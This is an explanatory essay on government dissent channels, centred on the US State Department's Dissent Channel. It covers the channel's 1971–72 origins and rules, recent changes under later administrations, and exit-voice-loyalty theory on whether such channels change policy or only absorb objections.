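# Formal Dissent Channels Inside Governments: Do They Change Policy, and Do They Make Staying Worthwhile?

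## What a dissent channel is and what it could do for someone who disagrees

A dissent channel is a formal route by which staff can object to a policy or decision outside the ordinary chain of command. The US State Department set up the federal government's first one in 1971 and 1972, after Secretary of State William Rogers found that he was not getting accurate information about the Vietnam War. It is still the best known, and the capitalized "Dissent Channel" refers to it. Other agencies followed, often after a disaster. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set one up in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island meltdown, and NASA did so after losing the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Officials who have used or run these channels disagree about whether they change policy. The answer matters to anyone in government who objects to a policy and has to decide whether to stay.

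A diplomat may think her government's policy toward some country is seriously wrong. If the policy is lawful, she has to carry it out as long as she keeps her post, because federal employees must obey lawful orders even when they disagree with them.

An official who disagrees with a policy can keep arguing through the ordinary chain, first with her boss and colleagues, then with other offices and bureaus. *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review of channels at six agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that former diplomats described this as arduous but that insiders generally prefer it. She can use the dissent channel to bypass her boss and put her view to senior officials. She can go to the inspector general, the agency's internal investigator, but probably to little effect, because inspectors general "are not to settle policy disputes", as Michael Horowitz,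 then chairman of their council, said in 2018. Or she can write to Congress, which the First Amendment and an old statute entitle her to do, though POGO's investigators judged these protections too weak in practice.

The remaining options break with the institution to some degree. She can leak her objection to a reporter and hope to stay anonymous. She can resign quietly, which ends her part in the policy but probably doesn't change it. Or she can resign publicly, using up her credibility to get one burst of outside attention. She can also take a less drastic step, such as asking for a different portfolio.

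### What a dissent channel is for

Dissent here means disagreement with a policy that may be legal. In June 1982, for example, a dissent message (a cable or memo sent through the Dissent Channel) urged the United States to attach conditions to recognising General Ríos Montt as president of Guatemala. The author questioned the government's judgement without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

Whistleblowing means disclosing suspected illegality, waste, abuse or danger. Lawrence Criscione, an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, did this in 2012 when he sent congressional offices a report on the danger to a reactor if a large dam upstream failed. Leaking means passing material to outsiders without authority. A dissent message can itself be leaked, as happened in 2016 when somebody gave the press one on Syria with 51 signatures. A personnel grievance concerns the employee's own treatment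 rather than policy. The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), an older edition of the channel's rules, allows an officer to file a grievance about an evaluation that criticises her for sending a dissent message.

It can be hard to tell whether a concern is a disclosure of danger or a debatable policy view. POGO's investigators give the example of an Energy Department employee who thinks that closing a programme for detecting nuclear explosions would endanger the public. The distinction matters because federal whistleblower law protects disclosures of danger but often does not protect policy views. The Office of Special Counsel, the agency that handles federal employees' claims of reprisal (harm to a career or standing because someone used a channel), told POGO that nobody had tested whether the statute covers use of a dissent channel. Someone who sends a dissent message therefore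 relies mainly on her own agency's policy against reprisal, and no outside body can force the agency to honour it.

Channels also differ in what they oblige leaders to do. A reporting mechanism makes leaders aware of an objection but need not settle it. The Dissent Channel is a reporting mechanism. The Policy Planning Staff, an office under the Secretary of State, distributes each message to a few senior officials and drafts a reply, but nobody has to decide whether the dissenter was right. A resolution mechanism must investigate an objection and rule on it. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a panel reviews the objection and reports to a senior manager, who makes a ruling that the employee can appeal. POGO's investigators found that resolution mechanisms take longer and require more of managers, but are much more likely to lead to identifiable changes. They exist mostly where the disputes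 are technical, which makes sense because engineers can often agree on what evidence would settle a question about reactor fuel, while no panel could rule in the same way on whether to recognise a general's government.

A reporting mechanism serves its purpose once leaders know about the objection and can weigh it. That isn't enough for the diplomat above, who wants to know whether anything happens afterward.

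### Two accounts of what happens next

According to the influence account, a dissent channel changes decisions through information and pressure. Layers of management filter out bad news, but a dissent message bypasses them, so the people at the top learn something they would otherwise have missed. The duty to reply may add some pressure, since somebody has to write down why the policy is still right. Berndt and Holzer defend a version of this view in *The State Department Dissent Channel*. They report that officials often include dissenters' arguments in discussions already under way, and that messages have prompted policy reviews and changed timetables. They also make the weaker claim that some messages that failed at the time influenced how leaders thought about the same problem years later.

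According to the safety-valve account, a channel mainly lets objectors vent, so they stay in their jobs and don't go to the press. The Dissent Channel's origins somewhat support this view. Leaks were rising across the government when the department created it, and William Macomber, the senior official behind the department's reforms at the time, said of dissent that "we want to keep it in the house". An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2011), the magazine of the American diplomats' union, argued that the Nixon administration misled the public by presenting the channel as a way to give rank-and-file diplomats more influence. Another writer in the same issue argued that dissent inside a bureaucracy works only once it has a formal institution behind it.

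The accounts lead to different expectations, though not everywhere:

| | If the influence account is right | If the safety-valve account is right |
|---|---|---|
| Policy changes | Some important decisions move the way the dissenter urged | Important decisions stand; any changes come on small matters, or where leaders were already moving |
| Replies | They engage with the argument and concede points | They are polite and restate the existing policy |
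| Leaks | Fewer, because the inside route gets results | Fewer, for as long as staff feel heard |
| Resignations | Fewer, and those who stay can point to something they changed | Fewer, and those who stay have changed nothing |
| Treatment of users | Leaders protect dissenters and seek their advice | Leaders avoid open punishment, but have no reason to listen |

Leaks and resignations are poor tests of a dissent channel, because a channel that works and one that merely soothes dissenters should both reduce them. Policy changes and replies are more useful tests. Several former diplomats told POGO that recent replies simply repeat the administration's position, which favours the safety-valve account. As for policy changes, the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *dissent in the foreign service*, from the Reagan years, describes a cable from an officer in Geneva who objected to a rigid rule on how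 American delegations voted on United Nations spending. It was one of the few dissent messages of that period to get serious consideration, though its subject was not momentous.

Neither account easily explains reprisal. Even a manager who only wants to contain dissent has a reason not to punish people who use the channel, because the next dissenter will hear about it and go to a reporter instead. Some federal employees hold a third, darker view, that the channel is a trap that helps management identify the disloyal.

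Both accounts can be true of one channel, and even of one message. Joseph Cassidy, a diplomat with 20 years' service, used the Dissent Channel about five years after the invasion of Iraq to challenge the embassy's political strategy there. He recalls learning that somebody had raised his message at the National Security Council, where the president's senior advisers coordinate foreign policy. He recalls no formal reply, and the policy did not change. Long afterwards, the Policy Planning Staff told him informally that his memo had merit, but not enough to stop what was already under way. He stayed in the service until 2015.

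The mix can also vary with who is in charge. Government Executive's *State Dept. employees praise Biden administration for encouraging dissent* (2023) reports that successive leaders have encouraged dissent to very different degrees. A diplomat can't assume a channel that worked for a colleague under one Secretary will work for her under the next.

### When a channel makes staying worthwhile

Even a dissent channel that has some influence gives an official a reason to stay only if it gives her influence she would lack both after leaving and if she stayed without a channel. For staying to be worthwhile, that added influence must outweigh the personal drawbacks of staying plus whatever her own work contributes to the policy she opposes.

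How much a channel helps someone who stays depends on what they could do without it. Someone who can already walk into an assistant secretary's office gains little from a formal message making the same points, while a junior officer at a distant embassy may gain a lot. A channel may also help people who never use it. Donald Steinberg, who helped create a similar channel at the US Agency for International Development (USAID) in 2011, remembered only one message coming through it in his time there. But after he announced it, more staff brought problems straight to his office, particularly about human rights in Myanmar and Syria. If the announcement caused that, a count of messages leaves out most of the channel's effect.

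Dissent channels compare less well with leaving or going outside the government, partly because a message that stays internal cannot widen political debate. Nick Schwellenbach of POGO told Federal News Network that policy dissent sometimes changes things, but mostly through the press or Congress rather than through these channels. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017) credits two leaked messages, on Syria and on President Trump's first travel ban, with helping to widen political debate about both policies.

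So a channel can reduce someone's influence as well as increase it, if it draws them away from a route that would have worked better. Thomas Boyatt, who led the department's efforts on Cyprus during the Turkish invasion of 1974, decided not to give his dissent to Congress or the press because he thought that would turn management against his message and against later dissents by others. He told POGO that he stands by the decision, but he has also written that it has haunted him ever since.

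Holzer, who used to oversee the Dissent Channel, warns would-be dissenters in a note printed with the article that they may have to use up social capital and should expect rejection at first. Cassidy advised a colleague not to use the channel unless this was the issue of her career. Dissent looks riskier now. In July 2025 the State Department added "fidelity" to the criteria for evaluating its diplomats, and by October 2026 press reports alleged that interviewers had asked candidates for senior posts how they had voted. A spokesperson called that an "absurd premise", according to the Hindustan Times' *US State Department rejects report of foreign service officers' loyalty to Trump*. The department's *Post Organization* (2026), another chapter of its manual, still allows staff abroad to use the Dissent Channel "without fear of pressure or penalty".

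The last item, her own contribution to the policy, depends heavily on her job. An officer who drafts the talking points for a policy she thinks disastrous contributes more than one who processes visas in another region, and she can reduce her contribution by changing posts. Holzer advises a dissenter who loses to be ready to implement the policy or choose another path, and notes that some of her predecessors moved to other portfolios while others resigned when they could not implement a policy. *Trust is Gone* (2026) reports a survey of active members that AFSA, the diplomats' union, ran in August and September 2026. Among the 1,061 responses, moral conflict was one of the reasons people gave for thinking of leaving, though 64% of respondents would choose the Foreign Service again. Neither finding isolates the effect of having a dissent channel.

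### Why the effect is hard to measure

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle. The State Department does not publish how many dissent messages it receives or how it answers them, and recent ones stay classified. Berndt and Holzer write that recent messages have led to new policies, but outsiders cannot check this without access to those messages. Even Congress has struggled to obtain one. In July 2021, 23 diplomats in Kabul sent a dissent message about the withdrawal from Afghanistan. A student brief from GW Law describes the long dispute that followed, in which the House Foreign Affairs Committee demanded the cable and the department argued that disclosure would threaten the channel itself. The messages outsiders can read are mostly very old or leaked, and may not be typical.

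There are also few cases. The department's retired files hold 404 dissent messages from 1972 to 2017, an average of almost nine a year. These are not a random sample of disagreements. Under the 1998 rules, the channel is for views that an officer cannot communicate fully and in time through regular channels, so most of the arguments that reach it have already failed elsewhere. One would expect a low success rate even if senior officials read every message with an open mind. A fair test would compare the results with what would have happened to the same objections without the channel, which nobody has observed.

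When policy changes, there are usually several causes. Early in 2013 the diplomat David Holmes sent a message arguing that the department's divided authority over Afghanistan and Pakistan was hampering its work there. The union gave him an award and credited him with prompting leaders to reassess their approach. The press later reported that the Obama administration planned to dismantle the special office he had complained about. The Trump administration ended the special representative's post, sooner than experts thought Obama's officials had intended. Holmes may well have started this, but officials may already have disliked the arrangement and found his message convenient, or a new president might have scrapped the post anyway.

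Most of the people telling these stories have a stake in them. Berndt and Holzer both defend the channel; Berndt is a historian at the State Department, and Holzer helped run the channel. The union gives awards for constructive dissent, and its write-ups are among the few public accounts of how dissent fares inside the department. POGO, by contrast, campaigns for stronger legal protection for dissenters, and Elizabeth Shackelford is a former diplomat who likened the channel to a shredder in a book about American diplomacy in "a dishonest age". They may all still be right, but a general claim from either camp is weaker evidence than a single case in which the message, the reply and the later decision are all on record.

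## How the State Department's Dissent Channel was created and how it works

The Dissent Channel's rules and much of its early history are public, and both are evidence of whether the State Department wanted to hear its diplomats' objections or keep them private.

### From the Open Forum to a formal channel

By the late 1960s many younger diplomats opposed the war in Vietnam. AFSA's history of dissent quotes a retired officer's count of 266 Foreign Service officers who resigned in 1968, four-fifths of them junior, though some presumably left for other reasons. In 1967 Secretary of State Dean Rusk had given official standing to the Open Forum, a volunteer association of younger officers meant to bring new or alternative views into policy debates. But the department still had no procedure for objecting to a particular policy.

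Richard Nixon came to office promising to "bring dissenters into policy discussions", according to The Foreign Service Journal in 2011. In April 1970 he announced the invasion of Cambodia, and a group of diplomats signed a letter to Secretary Rogers opposing it. Someone leaked the letter to the press while it was circulating for more signatures. Nixon telephoned U. Alexis Johnson, the under secretary for political affairs, in the middle of the night and demanded that the signers be fired at once. The department resisted and the signers kept their jobs, though Berndt and Holzer write that the pressure to silence them was intense. Nixon complained to Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, that "we have no discipline in the bureaucracy", according to The Nation's *The History of the State Department's Dissent Channel*.

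Accounts of the letter differ on the number of people involved and the date. The Foreign Service Journal's 2011 article counts 20 officers, while AFSA counts some 250 employees, of whom 50 were Foreign Service officers. Both put the protest in April 1970, but Berndt and Holzer date it to November. April or soon after is more plausible, because the letter was about an invasion that had just begun.

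William Macomber, then the under secretary for administration, had already launched a reform of the whole department in January 1970. Thirteen task forces worked for more than five months and on 20 November gave Rogers a 610-page volume with more than 500 recommendations. One was that officers should be free to submit a dissenting statement.

The department adopted the idea in a management bulletin on 23 February 1971. It allowed officers to dissent if, after carefully weighing all views, they could not concur in a report or recommendation, and promised that they could do so "without fear of pressure or penalty". The bulletin does not use the term "Dissent Channel", though people often date the channel from it. The department had not yet settled who could dissent, where the statement should go or what anyone had to do with it. In April, diplomats at the consulate in Dhaka tested the new right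 by sending what became known as the Blood telegram.

The State Department cabled instructions on 4 November 1971, emphasising "that all expressions of dissent remain, at least in the first instance, in-house". The chair of the Open Forum objected that these procedures did not oblige the department to act on a dissent. The forum asked for a designated office that would pass each dissent to a small group of senior officials and respond to its recommendations. On 8 April 1972 the department formally created the Dissent Channel and put the Policy Planning Staff in charge of it.

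### Better advice and fewer leaks

Rogers's wish for more accurate information and Macomber's wish to keep dissent inside the department are both on record, and the order of events helps in weighing them. Macomber began his reforms about three months before the Cambodia invasion, so the leaked letter cannot explain the whole reform programme, but it could explain the recommendation on dissent. According to AFSA's history, the Cambodia protest led the department to set up the channel. This fits if the diplomats wrote in the spring, months before the task forces reported. If Berndt and Holzer's date is right, the letter came too late to have much influence on the recommendation, though the leak could still have shaped the following year's instructions.

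Those instructions are the best evidence that the channel was meant to stop leaks. In November 1971, staff got roughly a private place to send objections, with no promise of an answer, which is all the department would have needed if it only wanted to prevent leaks. Five months later, after the Open Forum had asked for it, the department also made sure that objections reached people who could use them and that somebody engaged with the content, as it would if it wanted better advice. So it seems that the leadership insisted on privacy and the younger officers pressed for a response.

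Encouraging candour and keeping dissent quiet do not conflict much in practice. Diplomats may write more frankly to the Secretary if they don't expect to read their words in a newspaper, and Berndt and Holzer defend confidentiality for this reason. Confidentiality also protects leaders from embarrassment when they ignore good advice. Even if Rogers sincerely wanted both candour and quiet, the channel he approved may have kept dissent quiet without making it more candid.

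### One message, step by step

The detailed rules are in section 2 FAM 070 of the Foreign Affairs Manual. The account below follows the April 1998 edition, and details such as the list of recipients may have changed since then. Later sources agree with its outline. In 2011, The Foreign Service Journal described the same protection against interference and nearly the same deadline for replies, and the Congressional Research Service (2017) quoted the same promise of "serious, high-level review, and response".

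Suppose a political officer at an embassy thinks the United States should stop backing the local government. She can use the channel if she is a US citizen and a regular employee of the State Department or USAID. (In 1998 the rules also covered an information agency and an arms control agency, both smaller, whose functions the department later absorbed.) Retired officers can use it only if the department has re-employed them. The embassy's foreign staff, who may know the country best, cannot use it, and neither can contractors.

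Her subject qualifies because it is a substantive question of foreign policy. A complaint about staffing would qualify only if it had a significant connection with policy. If she suspected fraud, waste or a breach of the law, she would have to go to the inspector general. She also could not use the channel to challenge whether a document should be secret.

Under the State Department's rules, she and her supervisors should then make every effort to accommodate her view or report it through normal reporting before she resorts to a dissent message. She should also make sure that her argument is well grounded and that no other channel is available. If she is unsure, she can talk to Policy Planning in confidence. Policy Planning, the office that will answer her, may also reject her message if it does not meet the criteria, which include being "responsible".

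A dissenting employee can write a cable or a memorandum, but must put the words "Dissent Channel" in the subject line because a wrongly marked message may be misrouted or lose its confidentiality. The department encourages employees to show the message to their supervisor but does not require it. Nobody has to clear the text, and supervisors cannot stop or alter it. If an employee gives the message to the ambassador to send, the ambassador or a designated subordinate must authorise its prompt transmission, but this does not imply agreement.

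The channel offers dissenters confidentiality but not anonymity. The sample format includes the author's name and post, and at a small post someone senior is likely to learn of a cable before it is sent. The channel was originally meant for individual employees engaged with an issue, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2017), but nothing in the 1998 text forbids a joint message.

Policy Planning immediately sends copies of each message to the Secretary and his deputy, the chair of the Open Forum, the executive secretary and the under secretary for political affairs. If the author works for another agency, the head of that agency also gets a copy. The director of Policy Planning may show the message to other senior officials, for information or for help with the reply, but should consider its sensitivity and the author's wishes. Nobody else may see it without the director's permission.

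The director has two working days to acknowledge the message, and a substantive reply should normally follow within 30 to 60 working days. The embassy continues the existing policy in the meantime. This delay matters little when the dissent concerns long-term relations with a country, but some dissenters are appealing a decision before it becomes final, and a reply that arrives on schedule may be too late for them. Their best hope is that one of the senior recipients reads the message when it arrives.

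The rules forbid anyone to discourage an employee from using the channel or penalise her for it. Her performance evaluation may not refer negatively to her dissent or rely on judgements she expressed in it. The rules also forbid deliberately delaying her message or revealing it to people without authority to see it. She can report violations to the inspector general, who consults Policy Planning and decides whether to investigate. Offenders face discipline ranging from a reprimand to dismissal, and possibly civil penalties or, in rare cases, criminal ones.

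### What the rules leave out

On the policy itself, the department is obliged only to reply to a dissent. It does not have to act on the dissent or even order a review, so the channel only partly remedied the Open Forum's original complaint.

If the reply misses her point, the officer has no right of appeal, unlike a dissenter at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. She can raise the matter again through ordinary channels or perhaps send another dissent message, but that message would go to the same office.

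No independent person judges the argument in a dissent message. The chair of the Open Forum sees every message and must clear every reply from Policy Planning, but the chair's task is to make sure that the department follows its regulations. A prompt, properly cleared reply could satisfy those regulations and still be wrong about the country in question. The inspector general investigates reprisals and leaks of messages, not the policy.

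The rules make no provision for publishing messages or replies, even with the names removed. An official who discloses their contents to unauthorised staff risks discipline. This protects the author, but few people can compare her argument with the answer she got, so a weak reply does the department little harm. Publication would put more pressure on the department to answer well, but it would also make dissenters more cautious and give leaders a reason to treat a dissent message as a public attack.

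### Why the office that defends policy writes the reply

The official reason Policy Planning runs the channel is its mandate to "stimulate innovation and creativity in the Department". Policy Planning does not manage relations with any one country, so it should have less invested in a particular policy than the bureaus that do. Salman Ahmed, who became its director in January 2021, told Shawn Dorman, editor of The Foreign Service Journal, that Secretary Antony Blinken had given him the job of challenging groupthink.

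Policy Planning also works directly for the Secretary, which makes its replies more useful. A promise to reconsider something is worth having only if it comes from an office that can get the Secretary's agreement. A panel of outside experts could write a more impartial reply but could not commit the department to anything.

The drawback is a conflict of interest. Ahmed had worked on the incoming administration's transition team and took up his post on the administration's first day. Someone in his position has to answer objections to the policies of the people who appointed him. He may also ask other senior officials for help with the reply, and those who know most about a policy are often the ones who run it. They are likely to defend it with the same explanation they first gave the dissenter or her ambassador. The reply may therefore merely restate the policy, even if everyone involved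 acts in good faith.

Even without a say on the merits, the Open Forum's chair could act as a check by refusing to clear replies that do not engage with the message. That requires an active forum. In an interview with Dorman published in 2022, Ahmed said the department planned to relaunch the Open Forum that year, which suggests it had lapsed. A lapsed forum could hardly have monitored the channel, though the department may have given that task to somebody else.

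### The revival under Blinken

In October 2021 Blinken announced a plan to modernise the department, including an effort to strengthen the Dissent Channel. The Foreign Service Journal (2022) reported that he told staff "Dissent is patriotic" and said he was reading and responding to every message. According to Ahmed, he also reviewed each reply and asked for updates when the department had promised to act. The department would do more to explain to staff when and how to use the channel, and to managers how to protect those who used it.

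These steps addressed some of the gaps in practice. When a Secretary reads the messages, they get attention that the rules cannot guarantee, and when the Secretary asks about follow-through, officials are less likely to forget a commitment. But the steps depended on Blinken's own habits, which his successors had no obligation to continue. Ahmed did not announce an appeal, an independent reviewer or any duty to act. He also described the channel as a "two-way street" in which leaders protect dissent and staff convey it internally. This is close to the bargain of November 1971, with a firmer promise from leaders.

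When Dorman asked for examples of messages that had led to policy changes, Ahmed described general kinds of outcome. He said some of the dozen or so messages of the past year had given leaders more confidence to make changes they were already considering. Others had led leaders to reconsider a policy, though not necessarily to make the change the author wanted. In other cases, leaders disagreed and explained why. Confidentiality may have kept Ahmed from giving details, but he did not claim that any message had reversed a decision leaders wanted to keep. The outcomes he described are compatible with either account of the channel.

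Blinken also created a Policy Ideas Channel for staff with proposals rather than objections. It also had an entry test. Staff had to explain how they had pressed the idea with their managers and the relevant bureaus, what response they got and why they were now turning to the channel. Policy Planning would then consult the bureaus, and leaders would ask the bureaus to act on the most promising ideas. More than ten submissions arrived in the first 30 days, nearly as many as the Dissent Channel received in a whole year. Novelty may explain much of that, but staff may also find it easier to propose something new than to tell the Secretary that he is wrong. By December 2023, a column in The Foreign Service Journal (2023) was recommending the Policy Ideas Channel to diplomats, along with a "newly invigorated" Open Forum.

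### The channel's status in 2025 and 2026

Some of the published framework around the channel has since disappeared. The State Department's *Office of the Secretary of State* (2025), the manual chapter on the department's top offices, used to describe the Open Forum and the Policy Planning Staff. In the edition of 8 April 2025, a note that the section is "currently under review" replaces each description. The same note replaces the descriptions of the Secretary's own responsibilities and of most other offices in the chapter, so the change is not evidence that the department targeted dissent in particular. But the 1998 rules base the chair's monitoring role on the chapter's Open Forum section, and readers can no longer tell from the published manual whether anyone has that job.

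The Dissent Channel still exists on paper. The State Department's manual still gives staff abroad the 1971 guarantee almost word for word, with a mention of the Dissent Channel and a reference to 2 FAM 070 added. That paragraph dates from December 2006, so its presence in the manual shows only that nobody has removed it.

The State Department's *Review of official and personal capacity public communications* (2026), which took its present form on 2 September, covers employees who want to publish something about current foreign policy, even as private citizens. They must first have it reviewed by a supervisor and a public affairs officer, then send it to the department's public affairs bureau. The bureau has 15 working days to review an ordinary article and 30 for a book. In rare cases it can prohibit publication, and an author who completes the review can still face discipline. Views sent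 through the internal dissent channel are exempt from these requirements. The exemption makes the channel more attractive relative to writing an article, but only because articles have become harder to publish, and it doesn't make a dissent message more persuasive.

The "fidelity" criterion of July 2025 may matter more to a diplomat deciding whether to send a dissent message. A ban on mentioning the message in her evaluation cannot stop a supervisor who knows about it from rating her poorly for fidelity without saying why. She would then have to show that the rating was about her dissent. A 1976 State Department newsletter, quoted by POGO, complained that unsympathetic people "sometimes confuse 'dissent' with 'disloyalty.'" A formal fidelity criterion allows that confusion to affect a diplomat's rating, although the criterion alone does not show that anyone has used it against a dissenter.

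Changes to the disciplinary rules could add to a dissenter's risk. By the autumn of 2026 AFSA had counted 43 substantive changes to the manual's personnel volume since early 2025, according to The Foreign Service Journal's *FAM Changes* (2026). The department made them without officially consulting AFSA, which has lost its union status. One change dropped the standard of like penalties for similar actions. Using the Dissent Channel is not an offence, but a dissenter accused of something else would now find it harder to argue that the department was treating her more severely than others. AFSA has challenged some of the changes through unfair labour practice complaints.

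The State Department's recruitment site presents applicants with much the same choice that diplomats face later. Staff must publicly defend government policy despite personal reservations, but they can express dissenting views on specific issues through an internal channel. Anyone who still cannot defend the policy may consider "professional adjustments, including the option to resign".

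## Theory: why a sanctioned channel might move policy or absorb objections

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice), and that being able to leave gives them more influence while they stay. If he was right, a dissent channel should work best for officials whom leaders would be sorry to lose.

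### Voice and the threat to leave

Hirschman began with an organisation that is getting worse. Its leaders lose money or support when members leave, and they learn what is wrong when members complain. Either may lead them to improve things. But as more discontented members leave, fewer remain to complain.

Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, made these claims more precise with a model in which leaders and members divide something worth 1. Suppose, for illustration, that each side would get 0.2 if the members left. Leaders can keep unorganised members by offering them 0.2. Organised members can also bargain for half of the 0.6 that the two sides would lose by parting, so they get 0.5. If the members then find an alternative worth 0.4, they get 0.4 without organising and 0.6 if they organise. They are better off either way, but the gain from organising has fallen from 0.3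 to 0.2, so they are less likely to organise.

Hirschman thought loyalty helped voice because it stopped people from leaving too soon. Gehlbach found that the effect depends on the kind of loyalty. Loyalty that makes leaving painful, as for a diplomat who could not bear to leave the Foreign Service, lets leaders offer less and leaves members worse off. Loyalty that makes speaking up easier, as for a diplomat who feels a duty to object, may benefit members. Protection against reprisal works much like the second kind, since it also makes speaking up easier.

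One objection to Hirschman is that threatening to leave doesn't sway leaders who wouldn't mind the departure. Gehlbach gives the example of Russian workers in the 1990s, who often quietly accepted long delays in being paid. The delays were concentrated among employers who dominated the local labour market and had little to fear if workers quit.

Hirschman also thought of the decline as an accident that leaders would want to fix if they knew about it. A policy that a diplomat opposes is usually one that leaders chose on purpose, so telling them about it may achieve little. Hirschman's reasoning may still apply to results of the policy that leaders didn't choose. A Secretary of State who backs a foreign government without expecting it to collapse would want to hear from an officer who sees the collapse coming. But when leaders already understand and accept a policy's drawbacks, the dissenter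 needs some way to pressure them.

### When leaders can ignore an objection

Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, worked out what happens when the harm is deliberate. Their players are a government and a citizen, but they mean the model to cover most political situations, and it fits a department and a diplomat fairly well. The government has already adopted a policy that takes something worth 1 from the citizen. The game then has up to three moves:

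1. The citizen leaves, stays silently or objects. Leaving is worth E to her and staying silently is worth 0. Objecting costs her c, whatever happens next.
2. If she objects, the government either gives back what it took or ignores her.
3. If the government ignores her, she leaves or stays.

The government keeps the 1 unless it gives way, and it gets a further L whenever she stays.

Solving the game starts with the last move. If the government ignores the citizen's objection, she leaves only if E is above zero. If E is zero or less, the government can ignore her and keep both the 1 and her loyalty. If E is above zero, the government gets 1 by ignoring her and L by giving way, so it gives way only if L is greater than 1. The citizen can work this out beforehand, so she objects only if she expects to win and winning is worth the trouble.

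| | Government values her staying more than the policy (L > 1) | Government values the policy at least as much (L ≤ 1) |
|---|---|---|
| She would leave if ignored (E > 0) | It would give way. She objects if winning, minus the cost of objecting, is worth at least as much to her as leaving; otherwise she leaves | It would ignore her, so she leaves |
| She would stay if ignored (E ≤ 0) | It would ignore her, so she stays silent | It would ignore her, so she stays silent |

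Leaders can ignore an objection if the objector would stay anyway. Even if she would leave, they can ignore it unless they need her more than they need the policy.

A protected channel lowers c, the burden of objecting, but this matters only in the table's top left cell, because in the other three leaders would ignore the objection anyway. Suppose leaving is worth 0.9 to a diplomat with a good job offer, and c is 0.2. Winning would be worth 0.8 to her after subtracting c, so she leaves, even though the department would have given way to keep her. If a safer channel cuts c to 0.05, winning is worth 0.95 and she speaks up.

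Silence is hard to interpret in this model. Someone may say nothing because she is content, or because she cannot leave and expects leaders to ignore her. The East German regime depended on its citizens, but many observers did not see this during the decades when those citizens mostly kept quiet. It became clear after Hungary opened its border with Austria in May 1989, when East Germans could suddenly leave and protests soon filled the streets of Leipzig and East Berlin. Similarly, a dissent channel that is rarely used is weak evidence that officials agree with policy.

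The people with the most influence may not need to object. Clark, Golder and Golder added an earlier move in which the government decides whether to adopt the harmful policy, and found that the government holds back when it depends on citizens who could leave. In a department, leaders would drop a proposal in advance if it might drive out people they can't replace. The staff who use the formal channel would then mostly be those whom leaders feel able to disappoint, and the channel's success rate would understate diplomats' overall influence.

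When everyone in the model has full information, nobody objects in vain, though real dissenters sometimes do. Clark, Golder and Golder explain failed objections by uncertainty. A citizen may object because she wrongly thinks the government needs her. Uncertainty can also help her, since a government that can't tell whether she would leave may give way to avoid losing her. An officer who tells everyone she'll never quit gives up this advantage.

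Some scholars have concluded from formal work of this kind that power comes only from being able to leave easily. Schoppa disagrees in *Taking Voice Seriously*. He argues that people who can't easily leave have more reason to act together, and that their objections convey information as well as dissatisfaction. East Germany gives him some support, because the demonstrators who brought down the Wall had stayed in the country. His argument is also a reason to think that career diplomats can have influence, even though their skills may be hard to use in other jobs. Even if a diplomat can't credibly threaten to leave, fifty of them signing a message together can at least embarrass the leadership.

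Gehlbach's model makes the existence of dissent channels slightly puzzling. In it, leaders whose interests conflict with their members' always want organising to be harder, because organised members get more. Perhaps such leaders create channels because a confidential message from one officer is closer to a customer's complaint to a shop manager, a kind of voice that Gehlbach leaves out, than to collective bargaining. Leaders can safely make individual complaints easy, but they have less reason to welcome a channel where dissenters can find one another.

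### How colleagues can make a dissenter harmless

Leaders who aren't worried about losing a dissenter can make him feel at home instead of silencing him. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968), who worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, called this "the domestication of dissenters".

Thomson argued that a dissenter wants to stay in the group that makes the decisions, and his colleagues want a clear conscience about the side they are rejecting. Both get what they want if the group recognises him as its dissenter and asks for his views from time to time. When George Ball, the under secretary of state, began to express doubts about the Vietnam War, his colleagues encouraged him to act as their in-house devil's advocate and periodically asked him to speak as the war escalated. Thomson assumed that Ball felt good because he had fought for what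 was right, and the others felt good because they had listened, but the escalation continued. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he had himself enjoyed being his boss's "favorite dove".

Thomson also described an "effectiveness" trap. An official's most valuable asset is a reputation for being effective, and he can lose it by objecting too often. So he gives way on today's decision to keep his influence over a later one, and can reason the same way when that one comes. The trap also discourages him from resigning, because he would lose even a small chance of doing some good. Thomson thought this was especially true in the United States, where a minister who resigns has no seat in parliament to return to.

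Meanwhile the doubters helped to promote the war. The White House thought they were the best people to calm its critics, and one of Thomson's colleagues spent three-quarters of his working days on public relations for Vietnam. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*. He fought to add a question mark to the title but lost.

Thomson raised the best objection to his own argument when he conceded that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. Nobody can check this. Outsiders also can't easily tell domestication from an honest hearing, since a group can listen carefully to Ball, disagree with him and carry on. The effectiveness trap is a partial reply. An official can always hope to prevent a few bad things, however badly a policy is going, so the hope alone can't be a good enough reason to stay, but that doesn't show that Ball's hope was mistaken.

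It is unclear how far Thomson's argument applies to a formal channel, which did not exist when he wrote. Ball and Moyers were insiders who repeatedly raised objections with people they knew. Someone who sends a single message from a distant embassy has no insider status to protect, and the Secretary has had no chance to get used to her objections. The greater risk is that leaders get used to the channel itself and treat receiving and answering messages as proof that they listen. A later section covers experiments that test part of this idea by giving people a hearing but no influence.

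### Organised debate and checks inside the executive

In the summer of 1964, Johnson told his advisers to lay out every option on Vietnam. According to Thomson, they instead all agreed to recommend bombing the North and presented it alongside two options no president could choose, roughly blowing up the world or running away.

George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, proposed a way to prevent this. He reasoned that since officials will disagree in any case, a president should turn their conflicts into a balanced debate. To do this, the president has to make sure that somebody argues for each interesting option, make up for differences in the advocates' resources so that the best-staffed office doesn't win by default, and spot and correct breakdowns in the process before they affect his choice. George called this a "mixed system" because the president manages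 a debate among people from different parts of the organisation instead of leaving them to fight it out.

A dissent channel achieves little of this. It adds an advocate only when somebody writes. It provides no resources, so a junior officer still has no staff to develop her alternative, and she has no seat at the meeting where leaders choose. Her message may also come late. Thomson thought officials become harder to dissuade with each decision they take part in, because changing their minds means repudiating all their earlier decisions. By George's reasoning, the channel is a backup for when ordinary debate has failed.

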